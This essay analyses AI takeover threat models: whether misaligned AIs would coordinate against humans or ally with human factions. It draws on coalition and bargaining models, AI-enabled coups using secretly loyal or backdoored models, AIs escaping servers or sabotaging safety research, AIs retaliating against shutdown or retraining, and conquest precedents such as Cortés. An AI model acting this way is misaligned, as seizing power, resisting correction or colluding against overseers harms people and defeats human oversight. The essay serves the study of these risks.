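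The Hugging Face agents were newer than those in these studies, and much of their work was easy to divide, since hundreds of agents could try different approaches at once and share whatever worked. A takeover would probably include some work of this kind, such as finding weaknesses in thousands of computer systems. It would probably also require acting against several governments at once without any earlier step giving the plan away, which is much more like the tasks on which the teams did badly.

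### Humans and AI systems compared

The table compares humans and AI systems on the five parts of coordination capacity. "Measured" means somebody has counted or tested it at least once, and "argued" means the entry rests on reasoning or a few historical examples. The two columns come from very different situations, since the human cases include states with their survival at stake and most of the AI cases involve agents trying to finish a task.

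| Part | Humans | Current AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement about the facts | Measured: surveys find experts and the public divided about AI's dangers | Measured in one incident: agents quickly came to share beliefs, including a false one |
| Shared aims | Argued: closer on ozone than on vaccines, and doubtful on AI | Measured in one incident, for copies with the same problem; unknown for rival firms' AIs with power to divide |
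| Communication | Argued: very fast between governments, much harder among billions of people | Measured: over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, but many misunderstandings in coding teams |
| Binding commitments | Argued: strong inside countries, weak between nuclear powers | Measured in coding teams, where agents sometimes broke promises; argued for AIs that could read each other's code |
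| Detecting and punishing defectors | Measured for banned CFCs; argued to be difficult for secret training runs | Measured for punishment in one game with 2024 models, where it helped only one of them; unknown for current models in a real conflict |

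## Coalitions that mix humans and AIs

AIs that cooperate well with each other might also cooperate well with people. Most AIs already work for a particular firm, army or government, and they could stay on its side in a conflict. Anyone who predicts a war between humans and AIs has to explain why the sides would form that way, rather than as two countries with AIs fighting for each.

### Twenty superintelligences and humanity

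Yudkowsky offered an explanation in 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He imagined a world that contains humanity and twenty superintelligences that all want different things. Its "natural and obvious equilibrium", he wrote, is that the twenty cooperate with each other but not with humanity. (An equilibrium is a situation in which no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour.)

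He thinks this because superintelligences might come to trust each other by reading each other's code, which no human could reliably do. On this view, the twenty would leave humans out because humans can't verify the agreement. They wouldn't need to like each other or dislike people to do so.

People make bargains with surgeons and lawyers whose work they can't check, relying on courts and reputations to keep the other party honest. Courts may not deter a superintelligence, but nineteen other superintelligences might, if they had a reason to care whether it kept its word to humans.

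The economist Robin Hanson finds it implausible that advanced AIs would all naturally merge into one system and so escape the checks of competition. He argues that humans stage coups too, so we would need a special reason to worry more about coups by AIs. This doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, whose equilibrium doesn't require AIs to merge, just as firms can fix prices while remaining separate.

Hanson made a better objection in an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. Kokotajlo had said that AIs would gang up on humans as humans once ganged up on horses. Hanson replied that horses didn't build humans, or bring them up in a horse society where each human served a particular horse. Kokotajlo agreed that building the AIs gives humans a huge advantage, but only if humans use it to align the AIs or limit what the AIs can do.

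Kokotajlo also drew on colonial history, in which European powers constantly fought each other yet divided up much of Africa and Asia more or less peacefully. He imagined a Native American prophet telling his tribe to sign treaties and rely on the balance of power between the Europeans, which would have been disastrously wrong.

Colonial history partly supports Kokotajlo, since rivals did cooperate against a weaker country. In 1900 eight powers sent troops to China to put down the Boxer uprising, and two of them, Russia and Japan, were at war with each other four years later. But a weak state could sometimes become a colonial power or survive between two of them. Western warships had forced Japan to open its ports about fifty years before the uprising, and Japan joined the colonial powers by learning to build what they built. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent partly because Britain and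 France each preferred a buffer to a shared border, though it lost a good deal of territory.

Kokotajlo accepts that mixed coalitions could form at first. For example, humans and all but one of the AIs might turn on the remaining AI. But he suggests the winning AIs would turn on the humans next. The AIs would be getting stronger while humans were not, so the human members would eventually hinder the coalition more than they helped it. An AI at war with another AI could also fight more freely if it didn't have to spare civilians. He expects each AI faction to have human followers for a while, many of them won over by lies, and to get rid of them once the AIs have settled their conflict. He thinks that even AIs that coordinated only as well as people do would be more likely than not to stage a coup once they had a high chance of success.

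### Atlantis

Kokotajlo invented a scenario to test whether starting out as servants would keep AIs loyal. In it, Atlantis is an island in the middle of the Atlantic with ancient Greek technology and a great deal of coal, oil and gold. Cliffs surround it, so nobody can land without permission. European explorers find it in 1500 and begin to trade.

The Atlanteans have religious laws against learning any foreign language or understanding any European idea. They are allowed to fire a European gun but not to know how it works. Kokotajlo adds these laws because he thinks humans will be unable to keep up with AI research, however hard they try. The laws also prevent the Atlanteans from learning from Europeans as Japan did.

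The Atlanteans buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen, servants and managers. The Europeans all enter on terms the Atlanteans chose, and the change is gradual. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them by 100 to 1 and run almost the whole economy, including its research. Kokotajlo thinks the Atlanteans should expect to lose their rights or their lives long before then, and that the arguments for trusting AIs would wrongly imply that they needn't worry.

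The Atlanteans seem very unlikely to still be in charge in 1800. But the Europeans in the story arrive as adults with their own loyalties, whereas developers have some influence over their AIs' goals, and the comparison fails if that influence works well enough.

The case also does little to show who would be on each side. Dutch settlers and one Atlantean clan might drive out Spanish settlers and another clan, then rule the island together. Most Atlanteans would have lost control of their country without fighting the Europeans as a group. Atlantis is therefore a better argument that humans could lose control than that the conflict would be between humans and AIs.

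### Barnett's crowd

Barnett, who doubted that copies of an AI would automatically unite, expects no clear division between aligned and misaligned groups. He pictures people, firms, AIs and groups of AIs all competing with one another. He argues that most of them would get more of what they want by trading under a system of laws than by going to war, which destroys resources and might end in defeat. He adds that an AI would gain little by defeating humans who are too weak to threaten it.

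To estimate how concentrated power would be, he looks at wealth among individuals, power among nations and revenue among businesses. All three are distributed very unequally, but one party rarely holds more than 80 per cent of the total. He put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10 per cent.

One of his critics suggested comparing power among species instead, where humans hold a larger share than any nation has ever held among nations. The same critic pointed out that an AI might consider the damage from a war minor if it expected to build on the scale of the solar system afterwards, since even a fifty-year delay would matter little to it.

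Another critic asked what would happen if AIs came to own more than 95 per cent of all capital within a few years. Governments run by humans might well tax or seize it, and the AIs could see this coming. Barnett agreed that such a rapid change would be a serious problem. He also conceded that AIs might share a grievance against humans if the law excluded all of them, and he would give them legal rights partly to avoid this. Being excluded as a class could put AIs with nothing else in common on the same side.

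AIs with different employers could work together even without a shared grievance. An American advertising AI and a Chinese military AI might each have something the other could use. But either might also find a useful human partner, so the prospect of trade doesn't by itself put AIs on one side and people on the other.

### An informer among the AIs

The researcher Lukas Finnveden wrote that several misaligned superintelligences would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. He made this claim in the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted a critique by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin was responding to a scenario Kokotajlo had co-written, in which misaligned AIs take over the world.

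Tom Davidson, who also studies AI takeover, asked why AIs would collude with each other and not with some group of humans. A misaligned AI that sided with humans could inform on all the others. A plot would be harder to keep secret among AIs with different aims than among copies that all decide alike. Each AI would also have a reason to inform early, since humans would give a much smaller reward for a secret they had already heard. Davidson saw no reason AIs would find it easier to talk to each other than to people.

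Finnveden favoured offering deals to AIs, but didn't think this would reliably prevent a takeover. He thought that once AIs were capable enough, humans would probably be unable to judge which AIs were telling the truth. Davidson replied that some evidence might be simple. An informer could show that another AI had tried to copy itself out of its developer's servers, or had known the answer to a question and hidden it. AIs might respond by using only plots too complicated for an informer to explain, but this would rule out many of their plans.

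False accusations are another difficulty. In the case of the two states and three firms, suppose firm Y's model reports that firm X's model is plotting an escape. If the government believed the report, Y would gain X's customers. Y's model might be honest, or it might be trying to remove a rival before making its own escape.

Some in the discussion doubted that an informer would get what it was promised. GideonF suggested that one of three AIs might side with humanity for 80 per cent of the future's resources, rather than with the other two AIs for a third, but Thane Ruthenis replied that humans couldn't enforce such a deal. Finnveden thought it less than 50 per cent likely that humans would make a credible offer on this scale, even if it would save them. He expected AIs to be better at seizing such opportunities, because developers would keep making them smarter until the AIs stopped missing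 them.

Humans would be in a much stronger position if they had a trustworthy AI of their own to check what an informer told them. Buterin's proposals include giving decision-makers AIs only slightly weaker than the most powerful ones. Kokotajlo replied that in his scenario nobody has such an AI, because the leading firm's misaligned systems have already absorbed or outcompeted its rivals. He would be more hopeful if several American firms stayed within three months of each other and at least one had an aligned AI. He thought this unlikely because aligning an AI would probably set a firm back by more than three months. Davidson was less worried about a delay of even six months, because building the factories and robots needed for a takeover would take years.

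### Who would expel whom

Kokotajlo's question about whom the winners would turn on next has been studied mathematically. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied regimes where no court can enforce a promise, so allies who win together may turn on each other afterwards.

Each party in the model has a fixed amount of power. In the simplest version, a group can expel everyone else if it holds more than half of the total power. A coalition is *self-enforcing* if no group inside it could expel the rest and then hold together itself. A single party is always self-enforcing because it has nobody to expel. Members divide the gains in proportion to their power, so they prefer a coalition with as little total power as possible. The ruling coalition is therefore the least powerful one that is both self-enforcing and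 strong enough to win.

Suppose two AIs have powers of 46 and 44, and a united humanity has 10. The AIs together hold 90 and could expel humanity. But the stronger AI would then hold 46 of the remaining 90, more than half, and could expel the weaker one. The weaker AI foresees this and refuses to take part. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason. No party holds more than half the power alone, so all three survive.

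If humanity splits into factions with powers of 6 and 4, the AIs need only one of them. The two AIs and the smaller faction hold 94 between them, and this coalition is stable because the stronger AI's 46 is less than half of that. A coalition of the AIs and the larger faction would also be stable, but it would hold 96 and leave each AI with a slightly smaller share. The AIs therefore expel the larger faction. The smaller faction gains by helping them, since its share rises from 4 per cent to about 4.3 per cent, while the share held by humans as a whole falls from 10 per cent to about 4.3 per cent.

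A split doesn't always harm humanity. With AIs at 49 and 41, the stronger AI leads by 8, so neither human faction is big enough alone to stop it from ruling by itself. The weaker AI needs both factions, and all four parties survive. In these examples, humans are safe as long as their combined power is at least as large as the gap between the two AIs, and a faction becomes expendable when the other humans could close that gap without it.

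If one AI reaches 51, it needs nobody. It can expel the other AI and every human, however united they are.

Under the same rules, suppose Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences are almost exactly equal in power, and humanity has a tenth of the power of each. The stable winner is a coalition of humanity and fourteen AIs, which expels the other six. Fourteen AIs without humanity would not be stable, because the strongest seven would hold just over half of the coalition's power and could expel the other seven. Adding humanity brings those seven just below half. A fifteenth AI would also make the coalition stable, but it would take a larger share than humanity. AIs are unlikely to be so evenly matched, but the example shows that many AIs with different aims are not enough to produce the equilibrium Yudkowsky describes.

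The table shows what happens to some of these results when the parties' power grows or they can make binding promises. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model has no binding promises, so the last two rows use only its rule for sharing the spoils.

| Power of the two AIs and humanity | Binding promises | Who rules |
|---|---|---|
| 46, 44 and 10 | Nobody can make them | All three |
| 46, 44 and a humanity split into 6 and 4 | Nobody can make them | Both AIs and the smaller human faction |
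| 51, 39 and 10 | Nobody can make them | The stronger AI |
| 460, 440 and 10 | Nobody can make them | The stronger AI |
| 46, 44 and 10 | Only the AIs can make them | Both AIs |
| 46, 44 and 10 | Everyone can make them | The weaker AI and humanity |

Fixed power is a very strong assumption about AI. If both AIs become ten times as powerful while humanity stays the same, the gap between them grows from 2 to 20. Humanity's power of 10 can no longer close that gap, so the stronger AI rules alone. This supports Kokotajlo's prediction that AIs would eventually drop their human allies. But the weaker AI also loses, so if it foresees this, it has a reason to side with humans early and stop the stronger AI from growing.

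Binding promises change the result even more. If only the AIs can make them, the AIs promise not to turn on each other and expel humanity, and their shares rise to about 51 and 49 per cent, which is Yudkowsky's equilibrium. If humans can make binding promises too, the weaker AI does much better by allying with humanity. Together they hold 54, which is enough to win. The AI gets about 81 per cent of the spoils and humanity about 19 per cent, more than humanity would get from any other winning partnership. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his claim that humans can't use the AIs' methods of making commitments. AIs could be very good at keeping promises without threatening humanity if they could make those promises to humans as well.

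The model is heavily simplified. Expelling a party uses no resources and always works, everyone knows how strong everyone else is, and a party with 51 per cent of the power defeats the other 49 per cent without losses. Each AI is also a single party, though in practice it might be a population of copies that disagree with one another. Survival means only keeping some power, and in the version with a divided humanity, the faction that holds most of the human power loses it.

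### Rulers with loyal AIs

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine a mixed coalition that might contain only one human. They argue that leaders of AI projects, heads of state or military officials could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They consider this risk comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected.

Even a dictator now depends on soldiers, officials and workers, some of whom may refuse an order. AI could do all of their jobs without refusing. In the coalition model, suppose a ruler has a power of 10, the army has 48 and everyone else has 42. The ruler needs allies, and those allies might later switch sides. If obedient AIs take over the army's work, the ruler holds 58 and no longer needs any allies who could do so.

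Military AIs might be loyal to one person, openly or secretly. The head of an AI firm could have its systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors. By the time an army bought the systems, perhaps nobody outside the plot would know. Researchers have already trained models that hide one aim until a particular signal appears, though using such a model to stage a coup would be far harder. A small group could also keep the strongest AI for itself and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military computers. The group might not need to control many troops. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters kept the rest of the army from stepping in.

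*AI-enabled coups* includes a short story that combines these dangers. In 2030 the American government puts one man, Nathan Reeves, in charge of its AI research, and he gradually replaces his staff with AIs that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse his work, so he makes all later systems secretly loyal to himself, and outside testers don't detect it. When the president moves towards war with a foreign power, Reeves sends the army's robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

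In such a coup, one man and a great many AIs would defeat nearly all other humans and perhaps some AIs. The winning AIs could be perfectly aligned with Reeves, so protection against coups partly depends on AIs that will refuse some orders. One reader of the report asked why firms should train AIs that follow every instruction. Someone replied that firms could make them only for particular tests and delete them afterwards.

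Some precautions would help against both human and AI takeovers, including audits for hidden loyalties, monitoring of AIs' actions, and security that stops insiders from tampering with training. People who fear a coup may also choose worse remedies. A government might put its own allies in charge of the AI firms, or try to build the most powerful AI before its opponents do.

Another reader raised an uncomfortable argument for caring less about coups. Suppose rule by a small group would destroy a tenth of the future's value, and an AI takeover nearly all of it. If the chance of an AI takeover is above 10 per cent, a human coup that reliably prevented one would do less expected damage.

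The reply was that such a coup would do little to prevent an AI takeover. Its leader has to rely on AIs to fight and can't easily have people supervise them, because most people oppose the coup. This gives misaligned AIs a nearly ideal opportunity to seize power themselves. If they hand power to the leader anyway, they were probably already under control, and an AI takeover was already unlikely. In that case, the coup would mostly have replaced futures in which nobody took over.

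It may also be unclear who has won. Reeves might believe he is in charge while his AIs keep him in office because foreign governments prefer to negotiate with a person. If the AIs were certain to end up in control, his coup would have been an early stage of an AI takeover, even though humans had given every order.

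## Who could make a deal on humanity's behalf

Even an AI that expected to win a war against humans might prefer a deal, because the war would destroy some of what it wanted. Political scientists' standard model of when two enemies can reach a deal treats each enemy as a single party, but nobody can make a deal on behalf of all humanity.

### The bargaining model

The political scientist James Fearon set out the bargaining model of war in 1995. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies it to AI and humanity. In the model, two parties want the same resources, whose total value is set at 1. They can agree on shares or they can fight, in which case the winner takes whatever the war hasn't destroyed.

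Suppose the AI has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of the resources. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. Each would accept any share above 0.4, so both would prefer a deal that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6.

If the two parties agree about the odds, they can always find such a deal. If p is the AI's chance of victory and d is the fraction that war destroys, the AI wants at least p(1 − d) and humanity wants at least (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, which leaves them d to divide, the part that war would have destroyed.

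One reason wars still happen is that enemies disagree about who would win. If the AI and humanity each put their own chance at 70 per cent, each wants at least 0.56 of what is at stake, and those shares add up to more than the whole. At this cost of war, a deal is possible only if their two estimates add up to no more than 125 per cent. Goldstein thinks disagreement is especially likely between humanity and AI because nobody has ever fought such a war, and scores on AI tests don't translate into chances of victory. People who regard AI as a mere tool may think humans are certain to win, in which case a deal would be possible only if the AI rated its own chance at 25 per cent or less.

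A deal can also fail because the balance of power is changing. If the AI's chance of victory rises to 0.8, war is worth 0.64 to it, and an old deal that gave it 0.6 no longer satisfies it. Suppose humans foresee this change a year ahead, and humanity cares equally about each of the next ten years. War now is worth 0.4 a year to humanity, or 4 in total. If humanity waits, it might get everything in the first year, but the AI could then bargain it down to 0.16 a year, for a total of 2.44. Humanity does better to attack at once, and an AI that expects this has a reason to strike first. Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

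Some deals would themselves change the balance of power between humans and AI. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would humans who let an AI improve itself.

Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. States have often limited their wars by respecting conspicuous lines, such as a river or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, partly because each side had similar things to lose. AIs may have no cities or civilians. He suggests giving them a territory, possibly Antarctica, and considers a democratic AI state, which would at least have a government that could sign a treaty.

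### Whether AIs need a government

Goldstein considers the objection that AIs couldn't fight a war against humanity without a government. He replies that they might form one by voting online, pooling money in cryptocurrencies and punishing defectors with cyberattacks. They might start with strikes at the firms that use them, and later pay for shared research and a police force. He also thinks they could fight without a government, because guerrillas can do serious damage with little central organisation. He applies the model equally to a single superintelligence, a swarm of copies and a union of different AIs, provided they have enough power to compete with human states.

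A disunited group can fight more easily than it can bargain. A loose guerrilla movement, for example, can start a war that none of its leaders can end. If half the AIs accept a deal and the rest keep attacking, humans will have made concessions without getting peace.

In the online discussion of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a reader objected that the argument assumes humans and AIs each act as a unified party. Goldstein replied that he had discussed the unity of AIs without resolving it, but he didn't address the unity of humans. The paper leaves out competition between interest groups within a state because Goldstein thinks we can say little about what such groups will want in the future.

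Some of his remedies would make a general deal harder. He suggests hindering a joint attack by building AIs with a wide range of designs and giving each a strong attachment to a particular country. Fewer AIs could then promise anything on behalf of the others.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model the conflict as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each can attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them, and an AI attack is anything that might permanently stop humans from pursuing their goals.

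| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the AIs do, humans do better by attacking. Their payoff is 1,000 instead of 0 if the AIs attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AIs don't. The same is true for the AIs, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both attack and get 1,000, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration, and only their order matters to the result.

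They acknowledge that there are many humans and may be many AIs, and point out that models of war usually treat whole states as single players. They also suggest that law makes people act alike, since judges, police and soldiers will by default enforce the rights of whoever owns an AI. This is plausible inside one country but less so for two rival states, because a court in one has no power over an army in the other.

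Their account of how the conflict starts is also mostly about one firm. Its leaders want to replace an AI that has begun to pursue its own aims, and the law allows them to. The firm gets a better product, but the AI could retaliate against anyone who might help the firm, possibly all of humanity. In the model, this counts as "humans" choosing to attack, though a few executives made the choice and most of the people at risk may never have heard of the AI.

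Humans might avoid the conflict by promising not to delete AIs. Salib and Goldstein model this promise as a legal right that makes obedience less bad for the AIs. Humans still exploit the AIs and get 3,500, while the AIs get 1,500, which is better than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. But if the reward for a one-sided attack falls from 5,000 to 3,999, no such promise works. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AIs. The AIs also have reason to doubt the promise, since humans would lose something every year by keeping it and could repeal the right later.

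Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They have in mind ordinary bargains, such as computing power in return for a cancer cure, and argue that over time billions of these could make peace worth far more than victory. They don't expect a contract to cover peace itself, because after a successful attack there would be nobody to take to court.

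Suppose trade raised the value of peace from 3,000 to 6,000 for each player. Attacking a peaceful opponent would yield only 5,000, so neither player would gain by it. But a player that expected an attack would still do better to attack, so trade would make peace possible without guaranteeing it.

This proposal suits a divided humanity in one respect, because a hospital could buy a drug from an AI without anyone having to speak for the whole species. But each country would still have to grant the right and keep it in force.

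### Ten signatures

To see how human disunity affects a deal, suppose that war is worth 0.4 to the AI, as in the earlier case, and that humans offer it 0.5. If they break the deal after the AI has lowered its defences, it gets only 0.2.

If humanity is one party with a 10 per cent chance of breaking the deal, the AI expects a payoff of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47, and it accepts. If ten human parties each have an independent 10 per cent chance of breaking it, and any one of them can wreck the deal, the AI expects about 0.30 and prefers war.

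| Human parties | Chance that all keep the deal | What the AI expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 per cent | 0.47 |
| 3 | 73 per cent | 0.42 |
| 4 | 66 per cent | 0.397 |
| 10 | 35 per cent | 0.30 |

With these numbers, adding a fourth party makes war slightly better for the AI than a deal. The AI would accept a deal with ten parties only if each had less than about a 4 per cent chance of breaking it. A more generous offer wouldn't solve the problem, because the ten would have to promise the AI about 0.77, and humans would rather fight than give up more than 0.6.

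This calculation fits a promise that no state will attack the AI's servers, since one attack could be enough to destroy them. It doesn't fit a promise by ten states to supply a tenth of the AI's computing power each, because a state that broke its promise would withhold only its own share. Under that promise, the AI would expect 0.47, the same as with a single party. The calculation also assumes that each state's decision to break the deal is independent of the others'. If all ten would break it in the same crisis and keep it otherwise, they are no less reliable together than one state alone.

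Division could also make a deal *more* attractive to an AI. If any one of the ten states could provide the full 0.5 by itself, the AI would need only one of them to keep its word, and could choose the state with the best record of doing so. It could also have states compete for its help. Suppose a united humanity would have bargained it down to 0.42. Two rival states might instead offer 0.45, then 0.5, and keep raising their offers as long as losing the AI to the other seemed worse than offering more.

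The bidding is good for the AI but may be bad for humans as a whole. The winning state gets the AI's help, while people elsewhere may bear some of the cost, especially if the state offers resources it hopes to take from its rival. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* also considers that bidding wars might become so costly that some humans stop making offers.

### Factions at home

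In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other, but each also needs approval at home from a legislature, a party or an army. Putnam called the set of deals that would get this approval a country's *win-set*. An agreement has to fall inside the win-set of every country that must ratify it.

Woodrow Wilson helped negotiate the Treaty of Versailles, which created the League of Nations. The United States Senate rejected the treaty, and the country never joined the League. Putnam called this kind of failure involuntary defection, to distinguish it from deliberate cheating. An AI that had already handed over its weapons might be little better off if humanity's defection was involuntary.

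Suppose states A and B must both ratify a deal with the AI, which wants at least 0.4. A's legislature would approve up to 0.5, but B's would approve no more than 0.38 because its members think the AI is bluffing. There is no deal, even if both negotiators want one. If B's limit were 0.42, its negotiator could truthfully tell the AI that nothing higher would pass, and the AI might settle for 0.42. Putnam took this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who noticed that a negotiator constrained at home can sometimes get better terms abroad. A stubborn faction can therefore help humans or prevent a deal, depending on whether its limit is above or below the AI's minimum.

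A later government can also abandon a deal that an earlier one approved. In 2015 the United States and other powers agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Three years later a new US president withdrew from the agreement, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. An AI that expected to exist for decades would have to consider whether future governments would keep a deal made today.

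In most proposals for deals with AIs, the human party is smaller than humanity, usually an AI firm. A reader of *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* objected that technology companies have no political or moral authority to negotiate for their government, let alone for humanity. The author agreed, and would be happy for governments to take over the task if they took the risk seriously.

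The same post criticises the argument for deals that if an AI has a 10 per cent chance of taking over, all of future humanity would gladly give it 11 per cent of the future to stop it from trying. Future people can't negotiate, and living people can't commit resources that others will control long after they are dead. Many living people may also underestimate the danger, and those who don't might fail to coordinate.

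In the case of the two states and three firms, firm X could offer escaped copies of its AI a secure server if they came back. But state A might then seize the server, and state B would have made no promise. Firm X might still be the best party to make the offer. Outsiders couldn't easily do so, because a developer can train its AI to refuse deals with anyone else.

### Trade against conquest

Barnett is more optimistic. He expects most AIs to do better by trading than by going to war, and he thinks they could get most of what they want without a grand bargain. An AI could take a job and spend its wages on whatever it likes, and a very capable one would earn more.

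He also expects AIs to have reasons to respect human property. Most old people couldn't physically defend their savings, yet the young don't take them. AIs will become obsolete as newer models arrive, so they may not want to set a precedent for robbing the obsolete. Robbing humans would also weaken the laws that AIs rely on for their own plans.

Barnett sees no good reason to think that the usual causes of war, such as broken commitments and uncertainty about an enemy's strength, will apply between humans and AIs. Goldstein argues that both are especially likely to apply. They disagree largely about how fast AI will improve and how well humans can measure it, since stable, well-understood AIs would be much easier to bargain with. Goldstein's paper was partly inspired by an online exchange between Barnett and the writer Wei Dai.

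Critics also reply that a deal could be better than war and still be terrible for humans. Suppose an AI has a 99 per cent chance of victory and war would destroy 1 per cent of the resources. The AI would accept no less than about 98 per cent, leaving humanity at most about 2 per cent. Both sides would prefer this deal to war, but for humanity it would be a disaster compared with having no such AI.

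Barnett has suggested that people could live well on a tiny share, and this may be true if the economy becomes enormous, but until then they would need a larger one. At the population density of Bangladesh, eight billion people would occupy about 4 per cent of the world's land, and farms now take up about a third of the world's land. An AI that wanted to expand into space might value those resources most at the start, when any delay would hold back its later growth. Barnett doesn't claim that peace is certain, and has put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5 per cent if AI transforms the economy this century.

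Salib and Goldstein think humans could have something to sell for longer than many people expect. Even if AIs were better at every job, their time might be so valuable that they would gain by leaving some jobs to people. Economists call this comparative advantage. It gives both parties a reason to trade, but it doesn't guarantee that human wages would cover food and rent. Trade also requires humanity to be reasonably peaceful, and people who all want peace can still end up at war if one firm or government attacks on its own.

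### Offers an AI could believe

Recent proposals try to avoid the need for a treaty with all of humanity. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* is about AIs that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have much chance of taking over. Humans could pay such an AI to reveal its misalignment and help them handle more dangerous AIs later. The AI might accept because it has few better options and its successors may not share its aims. *Making deals with early schemers* concedes that an AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse.

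A deal might require humans to give up little. A reader of *Making deals with early schemers* pointed out that some AIs might get little extra value from resources beyond a certain amount. Humans could satisfy these AIs with a tiny fraction of what a space-faring civilisation would eventually own.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is most optimistic about buying evidence that humans can verify quickly. For example, a retired model could review its old work and point out where its copies sabotaged safety research. A promise not to attempt a takeover is far harder to verify.

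Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains that humans have so much control over an AI's situation that it may be unable to tell a real offer from a test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes a policy that an AI company could adopt so that its models could trust its honest offers. The policy would be most useful if the company had followed it for years before needing to make a deal.

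Even a genuine payment might be taken back. If a firm opened a bank account for an AI, someone could later empty it, and the AI would have no legal right to the money. The taxonomy therefore recommends quick payments that the AI can verify and nobody can reverse. Quick payments also suit a divided humanity, because a firm that pays today doesn't need to guarantee what its government will do in ten years.

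Some people doubt that bargaining with AI makes sense at all. One reader of Goldstein's paper compared AI to a hurricane, which can't negotiate. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* observes that it is hard to discuss a deal without imagining a creature that wants something. The taxonomy requires only that the AI behave better when humans make offers, and that its behaviour depend on whether humans honour those offers.

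Some evidence suggests that contracts can help AI systems cooperate with each other. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), language models played a game that combined bargaining with moving towards a goal. The models negotiated their own contracts, some of which became computer code while others were in ordinary language that needed interpretation. The contracts could improve cooperation beyond what the models achieved through ordinary trading. But the experiment involved only AI agents under enforceable terms, and a government cannot bind its successors to its promises about war by writing them into code.

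Humans could also try to become a more reliable party before they negotiate. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* imagines the United States and China agreeing to share some future resources while neither knows which will dominate. If they kept the agreement, each would have less reason to outbid the other for an AI's help. Forethought suggests that AI systems could help states bind themselves to such agreements, but the states would then have to trust systems that might have aims of their own.

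## How a divided population is conquered

An AI that can't reach a deal with all of humanity could still deal with some humans and use them against the rest. The usual historical example is the Spanish conquest of Mexico. It began with a few hundred invaders and ended an empire of several million people, and nearly everyone who fought on the Spanish side came from Mexico.

### The army that took Tenochtitlan

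Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, as Kokotajlo recounts in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). In September he reached Tlaxcala, an independent state that had kept the Aztecs out for decades. *Native conquistadors*, by the archaeologist David Carballo (Oxford University Press), describes how the Tlaxcaltecs and their Otomi neighbours fought the Spaniards in two battles, then allied with them and offered tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, shelter and knowledge of the country.

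In November Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city of over 200,000 people. He took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage and gave orders through him. The expedition was illegal, and the next spring the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice its size to arrest Cortés. Cortés left 200 men to guard the emperor, defeated the newcomers and recruited the survivors. By then the capital was rising against the guards. In the summer of 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out at night, with heavy losses, and took refuge in Tlaxcala. If the Tlaxcaltecs had turned them away, the expedition would probably have ended there.

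Instead, the allies launched a general uprising. Some city-states joined it, others stayed loyal to the Aztecs or tried to stay neutral, and a few joined and later left. When the final siege of Tenochtitlan began in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, against between 80,000 and 300,000 Aztec warriors. The city fell in August.

On these figures, Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of the army that took Tenochtitlan. If their allies had stayed at home, 1,000 Spaniards would have faced at least 80,000 Aztecs. If the allies had fought for the Aztecs, the Spaniards would have faced at least 160,000 opponents.

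### Kokotajlo's precedents

Kokotajlo was arguing that an AI would not need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. He adds two other conquests. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother and agreed to meet the Spaniards partly out of curiosity, according to a Macmillan textbook. They ambushed him, extorted a huge ransom in gold and executed him. Pizarro then allied with some of the Inca generals and ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca.

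Manco escaped and besieged Cuzco, the old Inca capital, in 1536. The historian Matthew Restall thinks Pizarro's forces would probably not have survived the siege without their Andean allies. The number of allies grew from fewer than 1,000 to over 4,000 as two of Manco's brothers and other nobles changed sides.

In the third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque planned to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, and had done so by 1513. He usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did. He too relied on local allies.

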